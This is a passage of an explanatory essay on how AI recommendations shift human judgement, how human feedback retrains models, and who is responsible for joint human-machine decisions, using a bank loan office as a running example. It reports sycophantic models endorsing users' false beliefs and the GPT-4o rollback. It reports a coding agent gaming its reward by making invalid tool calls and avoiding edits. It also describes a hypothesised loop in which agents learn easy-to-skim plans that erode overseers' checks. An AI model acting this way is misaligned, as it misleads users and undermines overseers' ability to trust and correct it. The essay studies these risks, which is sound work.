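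The results mean that a machine that treats human input as evidence cannot use a fixed error rate for the human. Suppose the machine gives an action a 60 per cent chance of being good, and the human approves every good action. If she also approves 4 per cent of bad ones, her approval raises the probability to about 97 per cent. If the machine's recommendation leads her to approve 35 per cent of bad ones, her approval raises it only to about 81 per cent. A machine that still assumed the 4 per cent rate would then put the chance that the action is bad at about 3 per cent, when it should be about 19 per cent.

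Nobody has yet measured well how the correlation between a professional's errors and a machine's changes over months of real work. A bank could measure this with two equally accurate models that miss different problems. Model A might miss unstable employment, for example, and model B undisclosed debts. The bank would randomly assign loan officers to work with A, with B or with neither for a year. Each month, every officer would also decide some specially prepared files without seeing any recommendation, including files with the problems each model tends to miss.

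If the officers who worked with model A began to miss unstable employment, and those who worked with model B began to miss undisclosed debts, the models would have changed their judgement. If all three groups missed the same files, the files would be hard to judge. If the groups stayed alike all year, the defenders of an outside controller would have the evidence they now lack. To detect a rise in the rate of missed defects from 20 to 35 per cent, the bank would need about 140 decisions on files with such defects in each group, with each decision made by a different officer. It would need more if each officer made several of the decisions.

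The same design would work for agents. Half of the officers in each group could receive the original documents, and the other half only an agent's summary of them. Comparing the halves would show how much of the problem comes from changes in the officers' judgement and how much from their having no information independent of the agent.

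## Whether human feedback reshapes the machine that it judges

If reading a model's recommendations for a year changes how a loan officer judges applications, the bank's next model will learn from the officer's changed judgements. Most experiments on human judgement leave out this effect of people on the model, but commercial AI systems do respond to their users. How quickly they change and how long the change lasts depend on how a person's approval reaches the model.

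### How an approval reaches a model

Human feedback affects a machine most directly within a conversation. A user who replies "too long" gets a shorter answer, but the effect ends with the conversation unless the product saves notes about her and adds them to later conversations.

Approval changes the model's parameters in *preference training*, which developers also call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual procedure:

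1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score. The scores should predict people's choices, so that if answer A scores *d* points more than answer B, people prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A lead of one point means that they choose A about 73 per cent of the time.
3. The developer trains the language model to give high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of the training.

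The people in the first step are often paid raters, but a developer can also use ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward.

Human feedback reshapes a model fastest when the model is trained on what users do with its output. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward used to train the model: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If she would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model earns more by suggesting nothing when *p* is below 25 per cent. Releasing a version and collecting the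 data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they used a similar method for Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. Such speed is unusual, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback is still central to training AI assistants, although developers now also use examples generated from written principles.

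### Ten rounds of approval

Suppose the bank's model answers staff questions about lending rules in one of two styles. Careful answers, which mention exceptions and doubts, are right 95 per cent of the time, and staff approve 80 per cent of them. Fluent answers, which are confident and easy to read, are right 85 per cent of the time, and staff approve 90 per cent of them. At first, the model uses each style for half of its answers.

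In each round of training, the bank multiplies each style's share by its approval rate and rescales the shares so that they add up to 100 per cent. After one round, fluent answers make up 0.45/0.85, or about 53 per cent. After ten rounds, the ratio of fluent to careful answers is (0.9/0.8)^10, or about 3.2 to 1, which puts fluent answers at about 76 per cent. A single round of preference training gives the same result as these ten rounds if the score is the logarithm of the approval rate and β is 10.

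| What the bank rewards | Fluent answers after ten rounds | Approval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting mix) | 50% | 85% | 90% |
| Approval | 76% | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Correctness | 25% | 82.5% | 92.5% |

A manager who saw only the approval rate would see it improve in every round, while wrong answers per 1,000 rose from 100 to about 126. This can happen without any preference for wrong answers, if the staff like the fluent style slightly more and miss some of its errors.

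The shift also depends on the starting mix of answers. If only 1 per cent of the original answers were fluent, ten rounds would raise that share to about 3 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given difference in reward, the shift is proportional to the product of the two starting shares. Training therefore has little to amplify when a model almost never gives a certain kind of answer.

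### Performative prediction and its stable point

The staff's approval rates are fixed in this example, but a new model may also change how people behave. The next round's data then depend on the model the developer has just released. Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

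Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that people produce when that model is in use. A developer who retrains looks for the model with the lowest expected error, or risk, on D(θ), releases it, collects new data and repeats the process. A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged:

θ* = the θ′ that minimises Risk(θ′, D(θ*)).

It is the best model for the data that its own use produces. The loan officer and the model had reached such a point when their risk limits drifted together to 6.6 per cent.

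Suppose the bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments cause some borrowers to default. The default rate is 4 per cent plus half the predicted rate. If the bank first predicts 4 per cent, it observes 6. It then predicts 6 and observes 7. The predictions continue to rise towards 8 per cent, where the predicted and observed rates are equal. The bank could not tell from the prediction error that its own pricing causes half of these defaults.

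*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives ε < γ/β as the condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point. ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, and γ measures how strongly the error curves upwards around its minimum. β here measures how sharply the slope of the error can change, not the training strength. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the data must change less than the model does. The bank meets this condition because each extra point of predicted default adds half a point to the actual rate. If it added 1.2 points, the predictions would go from 4 to 8.8 to about 14.6 and keep climbing.

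A stable model can still be a poor one. *Performative Prediction* shows that, under conditions like these, the stable point comes close to minimising the error a model makes on the data it produces. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best model, and one in which retraining leads to the worst model. The bank's question-answering model has a similar problem, because training on approval stabilises only when nearly all answers are fluent and accuracy has fallen to 85 per cent.

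The convergence theorem assumes that a model's error has a single bowl shape, so it does not cover large language models, whose error has many local minima. The theory still gives developers a reason not to treat a model as good just because retraining no longer changes it.

### Why preference training can favour agreement

The best-studied effect of approval on language models is sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues study a narrow form of it, in which a model endorses a false belief the user has expressed or implied. They prove that preference training increases this behaviour exactly when agreeing answers are over-represented among the answers that the reward weights most.

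They trace this imbalance to the people who compare answers. Whether mild training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The strong objection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine and makes the average slightly negative, so mild training will slightly reduce agreement even though raters favoured it in most pairs.

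To measure how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake, researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

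They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. The same optimisation can therefore make a model more honest or less honest, depending on which answers people reward.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse if the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because people may reward agreement with their own misconceptions. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are riskier than comparisons by independent raters, since users usually rate answers to their own questions. The loan officer is in a similar position when her decisions serve as the standard for a model that advises her.

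They propose lowering the scores of answers that agree with a false belief, just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the bank's example, the developer would count each approval of a fluent answer as eight-ninths of an approval, which would keep the two styles at 50 per cent each. The developer needs a reliable way to detect the unwanted behaviour, and training may favour answers that the detector misjudges. Their work on this penalty is theoretical, but they cite an earlier study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

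### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

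User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences and patterns of use. It was a poor independent check because OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. If users liked flattery, it would raise both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial.

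This is the clearest public case of user ratings contributing to a harmful change in a widely used model, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company has seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that they do so generally. After the release, OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, and concluded that something was wrong.

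### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They call a conversation *disempowering* if it gives a person false beliefs, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or gets them to act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these effects. To protect privacy, they had other Claude models classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the main classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's.

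The most common type of severe potential was for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, the assistant emphatically confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

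They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have made judgements or taken actions that were not true to their values, probably because users often expressed regret in these conversations. Developers are thus more likely to learn from ratings about harm that users notice than about harm that leaves them satisfied.

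These high ratings need not carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model to choose among them. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set did not substantially change the proportion of disempowering answers, so the reward model lacked the clear bias of the raw ratings but did not correct the problem either. A developer who added raw ratings directly to the reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would have less protection from that bias.

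The study has important limits. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different answers. The classifier for the artificial prompts was noisy. The first two authors worked at Anthropic. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop might explain the rise, but so might a change in which users gave ratings or a greater willingness to discuss personal problems. The researchers do not attribute it to any single cause.

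### Whether tired approval trains a machine to invite more of it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose a loop that would also change the overseer. It starts with approval fatigue, in which a tired user quickly approves an AI agent's plans if they read well. The developer treats her approvals as successes and trains the agent on them. The agent then produces more confident summaries, interrupts her less, and presents oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This makes careful review even less likely, so the next approvals are worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody has to intend this result. It can happen whenever a developer rewards approval but wants correct work that someone has checked.

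Mitchell and colleagues call this a *potential* loop, and it remains a hypothesis. Evidence supports some of its parts, but they report no experiment in which approvals from tired people made an agent's output harder to oversee.

The hypothesis also depends on how fatigue changes approval. If tired staff at the bank approved 98 per cent of both fluent and careful answers, training on their approvals would not change the mix. If they approved 98 per cent of fluent answers but still only 80 per cent of careful ones, ten rounds would raise the fluent share to about 88 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for alert staff. Approval would reach about 96 per cent and accuracy would fall to about 86 per cent. The loop therefore requires people to relax their standards more for easy reading than for difficult reading. This is plausible, but researchers would need to measure it.

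Cursor has seen something similar in a deployed product. Its developers originally discarded training examples in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The agent began to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. In both cases, the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring rather than a person's tiredness, but training on real use had taught it to avoid an unfavourable judgement.

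### The case against a strong effect

Many approvals never change a model's parameters. A tired user's click on "approve" may authorise an agent's action, but it has no effect on the next model if the developer does not train on it. In September 2025, Jain described most other providers of language models as using fixed datasets or paid raters.

Updates are also usually slow, and developers test them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the April 2025 failure. Its tests included standard questions, expert trials and safety checks. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Even Cursor tests each new version before releasing it. These checks make a runaway loop less likely, though the GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's checks at the time.

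A slow cycle can also carry a fault into the next model. After the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward for a "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such metaphors. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause. The reward was for a writing style and did not come from user ratings, so the case shows only that a side effect of training can outlast the version in which it began.

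Developers can also replace human approval with rewards for results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid. In the bank's example, rewarding correctness would reduce the share of fluent answers to about 25 per cent and raise accuracy to 92.5 per cent, even though staff would like the answers less. But a model may exploit a badly designed test, and many questions, such as whether to grant a loan, have no answer that a computer can check at the time.

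Another option is to have AI systems rate the answers. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting models. But it also weakens the feedback loop they describe, because human approvals that no longer train the system cannot teach it to exploit tired people. The bias could still survive if the AI raters had learned from human preferences.

Human feedback often improves a model. In a trial of Cursor's coding agent, the version trained on users' responses produced edits that were 2.3 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These are the company's own figures, but an edit remaining in the code is better evidence of quality than a user accepting it at first glance. Jackson and colleagues argue that poor work is less likely to get past real users than artificial tests, because users need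 the work done. Their argument is most convincing where users eventually discover mistakes, as programmers often do when their code fails.

The evidence supports the claim that human feedback reshapes some deployed models and sometimes makes them more agreeable but less accurate. It doesn't yet show that the resulting models weaken their overseers' judgement and then learn from that weakened judgement.

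### What developers could publish

Developers have much of the data needed to settle the question. They could publish how many user approvals they use in training and how heavily they weight them against other rewards. They could also train two copies of a model that differ only in whether user ratings count towards the reward, and have people who have used neither copy check a random sample of the answers. If ratings lowered accuracy from 90 to 87.4 per cent, as in the bank's example, checking about 2,300 answers from each copy would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Developers could then repeat the comparison with all the other planned changes included, since the GPT-4o case suggests that changes that look harmless separately may cause trouble together.

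Testing the tired-approval hypothesis requires a different experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show more signs of fatigue. This would be a useful warning, but it could not show whether training on tired approvals had changed the style. A developer could instead randomly assign similar tasks to the beginning or end of overseers' shifts, then train one copy of an agent on the early approvals and another on the late ones. Rested reviewers would examine both copies' work without knowing which was which, and independent experts would count the errors the reviewers missed. If reviewers approved the late-shift copy's work faster and missed a larger share of its errors, training on tired approvals would have made the agent's work more likely to be approved without careful checking.

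## Who is responsible when human and machine decide together

Suppose a bank trains a model on approvals by tired loan officers, the model recommends a bad loan, and one of those officers signs it. She can say that the model recommended the loan, the developer can say that the model learned from the officers' approvals, and the manager can say that the model passed its tests. All three may be telling the truth, but the borrower who loses his home may still want to know which of them should be held responsible.

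Responsibility was easier to assign under the assumption that human and machine are separate. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses the operating manual to explain how responsibility was traditionally divided. A manual describes what a machine will do in normal use, and so transfers control of it from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

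This division follows from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. They have to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. Sometimes nobody meets these conditions. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

### The responsibility gap

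Matthias then imagines that the Mars vehicle learns. It films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it now falls into a hole, no command from the operator sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle chose its route using data it collected after landing. Matthias calls this a *responsibility gap*, a case in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to be fairly held responsible for them.

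Machines that learn by trial and error while in use are bound to make some errors. A lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually become as short as possible, but cannot predict that particular wait.

Matthias rejects two remedies. The first is to have an expert check each output and take responsibility for it, but people often use such machines because no expert is available, or because the machine works too fast or has information that the expert lacks. The second is for the manufacturer to publish statistics, but a figure such as "97 per cent of lifts run close to their best" does not guarantee that a lift will avoid a particular error.

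He dismisses statistics too quickly. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, so someone can be responsible for exposing people to a risk without knowing whom it will harm. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the example of a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin and cannot then blame the coin. The randomness of a loan model therefore creates no responsibility gap by itself if the bank knew the odds when it chose the model. Learning is a more serious problem because it can change the odds after the bank has chosen the model.

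The hypothetical bank is better placed than the lift manufacturer, since its model changes only every three months and the bank can test each version. But the bank's officers help to shape the model. Matthias describes learning as a transfer of control from the programmer to the machine's surroundings, including its users. An officer gains very little of this control, because her decisions are a small part of the training data and she cannot find out what the model learned from them. This weakens the case for giving her some of the responsibility that the programmer loses.

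Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist, and others doubt that they are bad in themselves, as Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. Among those who take the gaps seriously, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin propose treating the drivers of self-driving cars as collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Such a scheme could compensate the borrower who lost his home, but he would still not learn from it why the bank made the loan. A flat charge would also give no particular person a reason to prevent another loan like it.

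### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to prevent these gaps. They start from the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners introduced in the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what it required. A person who presses a button whenever a light comes on does not have meaningful control. Nor does a person who can influence a machine but has no realistic idea of what it can do.

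Their account adapts a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that somebody in the street needs his help and still be unable to go out, so the process behind his behaviour does not respond well enough to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count machines as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

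- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design or use the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if the circumstances were different. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A probabilistic system can satisfy the tracking condition, although somebody may have to decide how reliably it must respond. That depends on the setting. For example, a robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

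Under tracing, a person can be responsible for an accident because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. Responsibility can also trace back to other people. A pilot should check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If they did their part badly, they may be responsible for an accident. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

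### Two ways to run the loan office

Suppose the bank's policy is to refuse any loan that the applicant could repay only by selling their home. Before it releases a model, the bank prepares 500 pairs of files. The two files in a pair differ only in whether the applicant could cover the repayments from income or only by selling the home. The model's recommendation should differ between them. The bank then varies details that should not matter, such as the time of day an officer opened the file, and the recommendation should stay the same. The bank requires the right response in 98 per cent of pairs, and repeats the test whenever the policy or the model changes.

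The head of lending has studied the results and knows that the model is weak on self-employed applicants, so she sends their files to an officer who decides without it. She can withdraw the model at any time and accepts that she must answer for its loans. This arrangement plausibly meets both conditions, even though she never sees most of the files. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a person can be in control without being close to the decision in space or time.

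A second bank buys its model from a software company. The company's engineers know the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, but they assume loan officers will catch its mistakes. The officers know they are responsible for what they sign, but they believe the model works equally well for everyone. Tracing fails because no one both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure in an army. The programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. Training the loan officers in the model's weaknesses might help the bank, but requiring a second signature on each loan would not.

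The second bank could also fail the tracking condition through feedback. If its officers approve more files late in the day because they are tired, and the model trains on their decisions, it may learn to recommend approval for files opened late. The model would then respond reliably to the officers' fatigue, which is not a reason to lend.

Tracking becomes harder to judge if the model has changed the officers' own standards. An officer whose limit on default risk has drifted from 5 to 6.6 per cent may sincerely believe that 6.6 is right, and a model retrained on her decisions will track her present reasons closely. Fischer and Ravizza's theory excludes processes that people have reason not to regard as their own, including those resulting from manipulation or strong nudging. But nobody set out to manipulate the officer, and people pick up standards from their colleagues all the time. She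 could better claim the new limit as her own if she knew how the model had influenced her and still endorsed the limit after seeing how the loans turned out. However, the participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiments were poor judges of how much an algorithm had influenced them.

A system can meet both conditions and still do harm. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war. She is clearly guilty because she controls the weapon. The account is meant to help us determine whether somebody is answerable for what a system does, and we need a further moral judgement to decide whether they used it well.

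Engineers also need a way to tell when the conditions hold. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, finds that the account does not yet give them enough explicit guidance. He describes an earlier method for automated driving that estimates how much meaningful control each person involved can exert and combines the estimates into a score for tracing. A bank could use a similar score to compare two arrangements, but somebody would still have to set the minimum acceptable score.

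### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking requires a system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, and they allow a system to depart from its operator's reasons if it follows the relevant reasons of others, such as legislators or its designers. For a self-driving car, they would put the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road above one driver's personal interpretation of them.

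A loan office has no ranking this obvious. The directors may want to lend more, the regulator wants the bank to stay solvent, the officer wants to give a struggling family a chance, and the applicant wants a loan he can afford. A model that follows the directors' reasons may look out of control to the officer.

Veluwenkamp points out a second ambiguity. A *motivating reason* is the reason for which someone acts, and a *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Similarly, a loan officer who rejects an applicant because of a false rumour that his employer is closing has a motivating reason for the rejection but no normative one.

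Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. People who act under hypnosis or from an irresistible addiction also have motivating reasons, so responding to motivating reasons cannot be what makes someone responsible. If he is right, training a model only on loan officers' decisions is a poor way to make it track normative reasons, because the decisions reflect whatever moved the officers, whether or not it was true or relevant. Repayment records would correct some of the officers' factual mistakes but could not show whether a loan was fair.

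His distinction identifies the right kind of reason without identifying the right person. Some moral theories hold that everyone has the same reasons, for example to bring about the best outcome overall. If so, a model that tracked the officer's reasons would also track her manager's, and tracking could not help show which of them was responsible. Veluwenkamp therefore argues that tracking can play an important role in assigning responsibility only if reasons may differ from person to person. If they do differ, somebody has to choose between them.

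This is a limit of the account, though perhaps not a reason to reject it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the definition may disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow. A bank could record in advance whose reasons prevail on each question, such as the regulator's on total risk and the officer's on hardship. The people who made that choice would then be answerable for it.

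### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, finds that after an accident the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, whereas the idea of a responsibility gap suggests that nobody will take it. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had only limited control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

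One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They could not directly read the water level they needed to know, and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had not shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline attributed it mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this explanation left out the designers, managers and regulators who had created the conditions for their mistake.

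Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type. According to Elish, an autopilot meets American certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The pilot may be unable to use that time well, for the reasons Bainbridge described, but the autopilot will not officially have failed, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned.

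The pattern appeared again in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in safety features were switched off while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician's rapid typing had triggered the fault, but newspapers blamed the computer. The technician had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had placed the fault with the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident, and that what the operator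 could see and do also matters. A handful of cases can suggest this pattern but cannot show how common it is. Elish studies public blame, mainly in the United States, and does not address legal liability.

Bad loans come to light slowly, which might protect the officer, but her signature is on every one. Suppose she would approve 5 out of 100 bad applications working alone, but 35 if the model recommended approving them. Vicente and Matute found roughly these error rates in their experiments with tissue samples. The recommendations account for about 30 of the 35 bad loans, although nobody can tell which 30. Investigators who looked only at signatures would blame her for all 35, even though they would find her competent if they tested her without the model.

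The manager who decided that officers should see the recommendation first could have measured and reduced this effect. He is therefore mainly responsible for the extra 30, even though he could not have predicted any one of them. The officer is still responsible for a file that she had time to read but did not. But she may have had little real choice. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes people who can no longer steer an intelligent system effectively but remain technically "in-the-loop", or legally liable for it.

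A bank might try to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition by having every officer sign a statement accepting responsibility for the model. This would create a crumple zone, and the signed statements wouldn't meet the condition unless the officers were also in a position to understand the model. The condition is less helpful after an accident like Three Mile Island, where several people each controlled part of what went wrong, because it requires at least one responsible person but gives no rule for dividing the blame among many.

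### When the machine checks the human

In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) discuss what would follow if AI controlled the human in armed conflict, policing and disaster relief, where people must decide quickly, under stress and with limited information. They hold that humans should remain morally responsible for such decisions because lives may be at stake.

In the loan office, the model could check the officer's decision only after she had made it, and warn her if it seemed to break the bank's policy. If she could override the warning, the decision would still be hers, and she could no longer claim that nobody had warned her. If the model could block the loan, whoever gave it that power would be accountable for the good applicants it turned away.

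A warning increases her responsibility only if it is informative. Suppose she makes 20 wrong decisions in 1,000, and the model flags 80 per cent of these but also 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones. She would receive 16 justified warnings and 49 mistaken ones. Since about three out of four warnings would be wrong, dismissing one would by itself be weak evidence of carelessness. The bank would need to know whether the warning gave her a reason she could check. If the bank had trained the model on her past decisions, it might also miss the errors she makes most often.

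### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. Baum and Laux report that many people read the article as requiring a human in the loop who must approve the decision. This reading gives a company a reason to add a signature, and a company that wants to save time may choose someone who signs without checking the decision.

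The EU's Court of Justice made this strategy riskier in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The legally important decision may therefore happen before anyone at the lender opens the file. In such cases, the agency cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by pointing to a human at the end of the process, which makes it harder to shift the blame onto that person.

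If the hypothetical bank bought its scores from an agency and its officers almost always followed them, the scores might count as decisions even if they were very accurate, because the test concerns how heavily the lender relies on them. The answer would be less clear if officers often departed from the scores after examining the files. Baum and Laux say their distinction between gates and switches can help frame the question of what legally counts as a decision but cannot settle it.

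The EU AI Act divides duties between a *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service, and a *deployer*, who uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds its own model is both. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for others.

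Making people aware of the danger may achieve little on its own. In the largest of Vicente and Matute's experiments on warnings, a general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. A provider that relied on such a warning would hardly make the loan officer's decisions safer. The warning could even leave her worse off, because the bank could later say she knew about the danger. Telling her that the model is weak on self-employed applicants would be more useful, since she could examine their files more closely.

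A duty to prevent automation bias in each decision would be hard to enforce. When an officer approves a loan that the model recommended, the record looks the same whether she thought about it or not. However, the bias does show up in approval rates across many decisions. A regulator could require the bank to test its officers on faulty files with and without recommendations. If they approved many more of these files when the model recommended approval, the bank would have evidence of a problem that no officer could have found from her own work alone. The managers who decide when officers see the recommendation and how long they have to read each file would then have a duty to reduce that difference.

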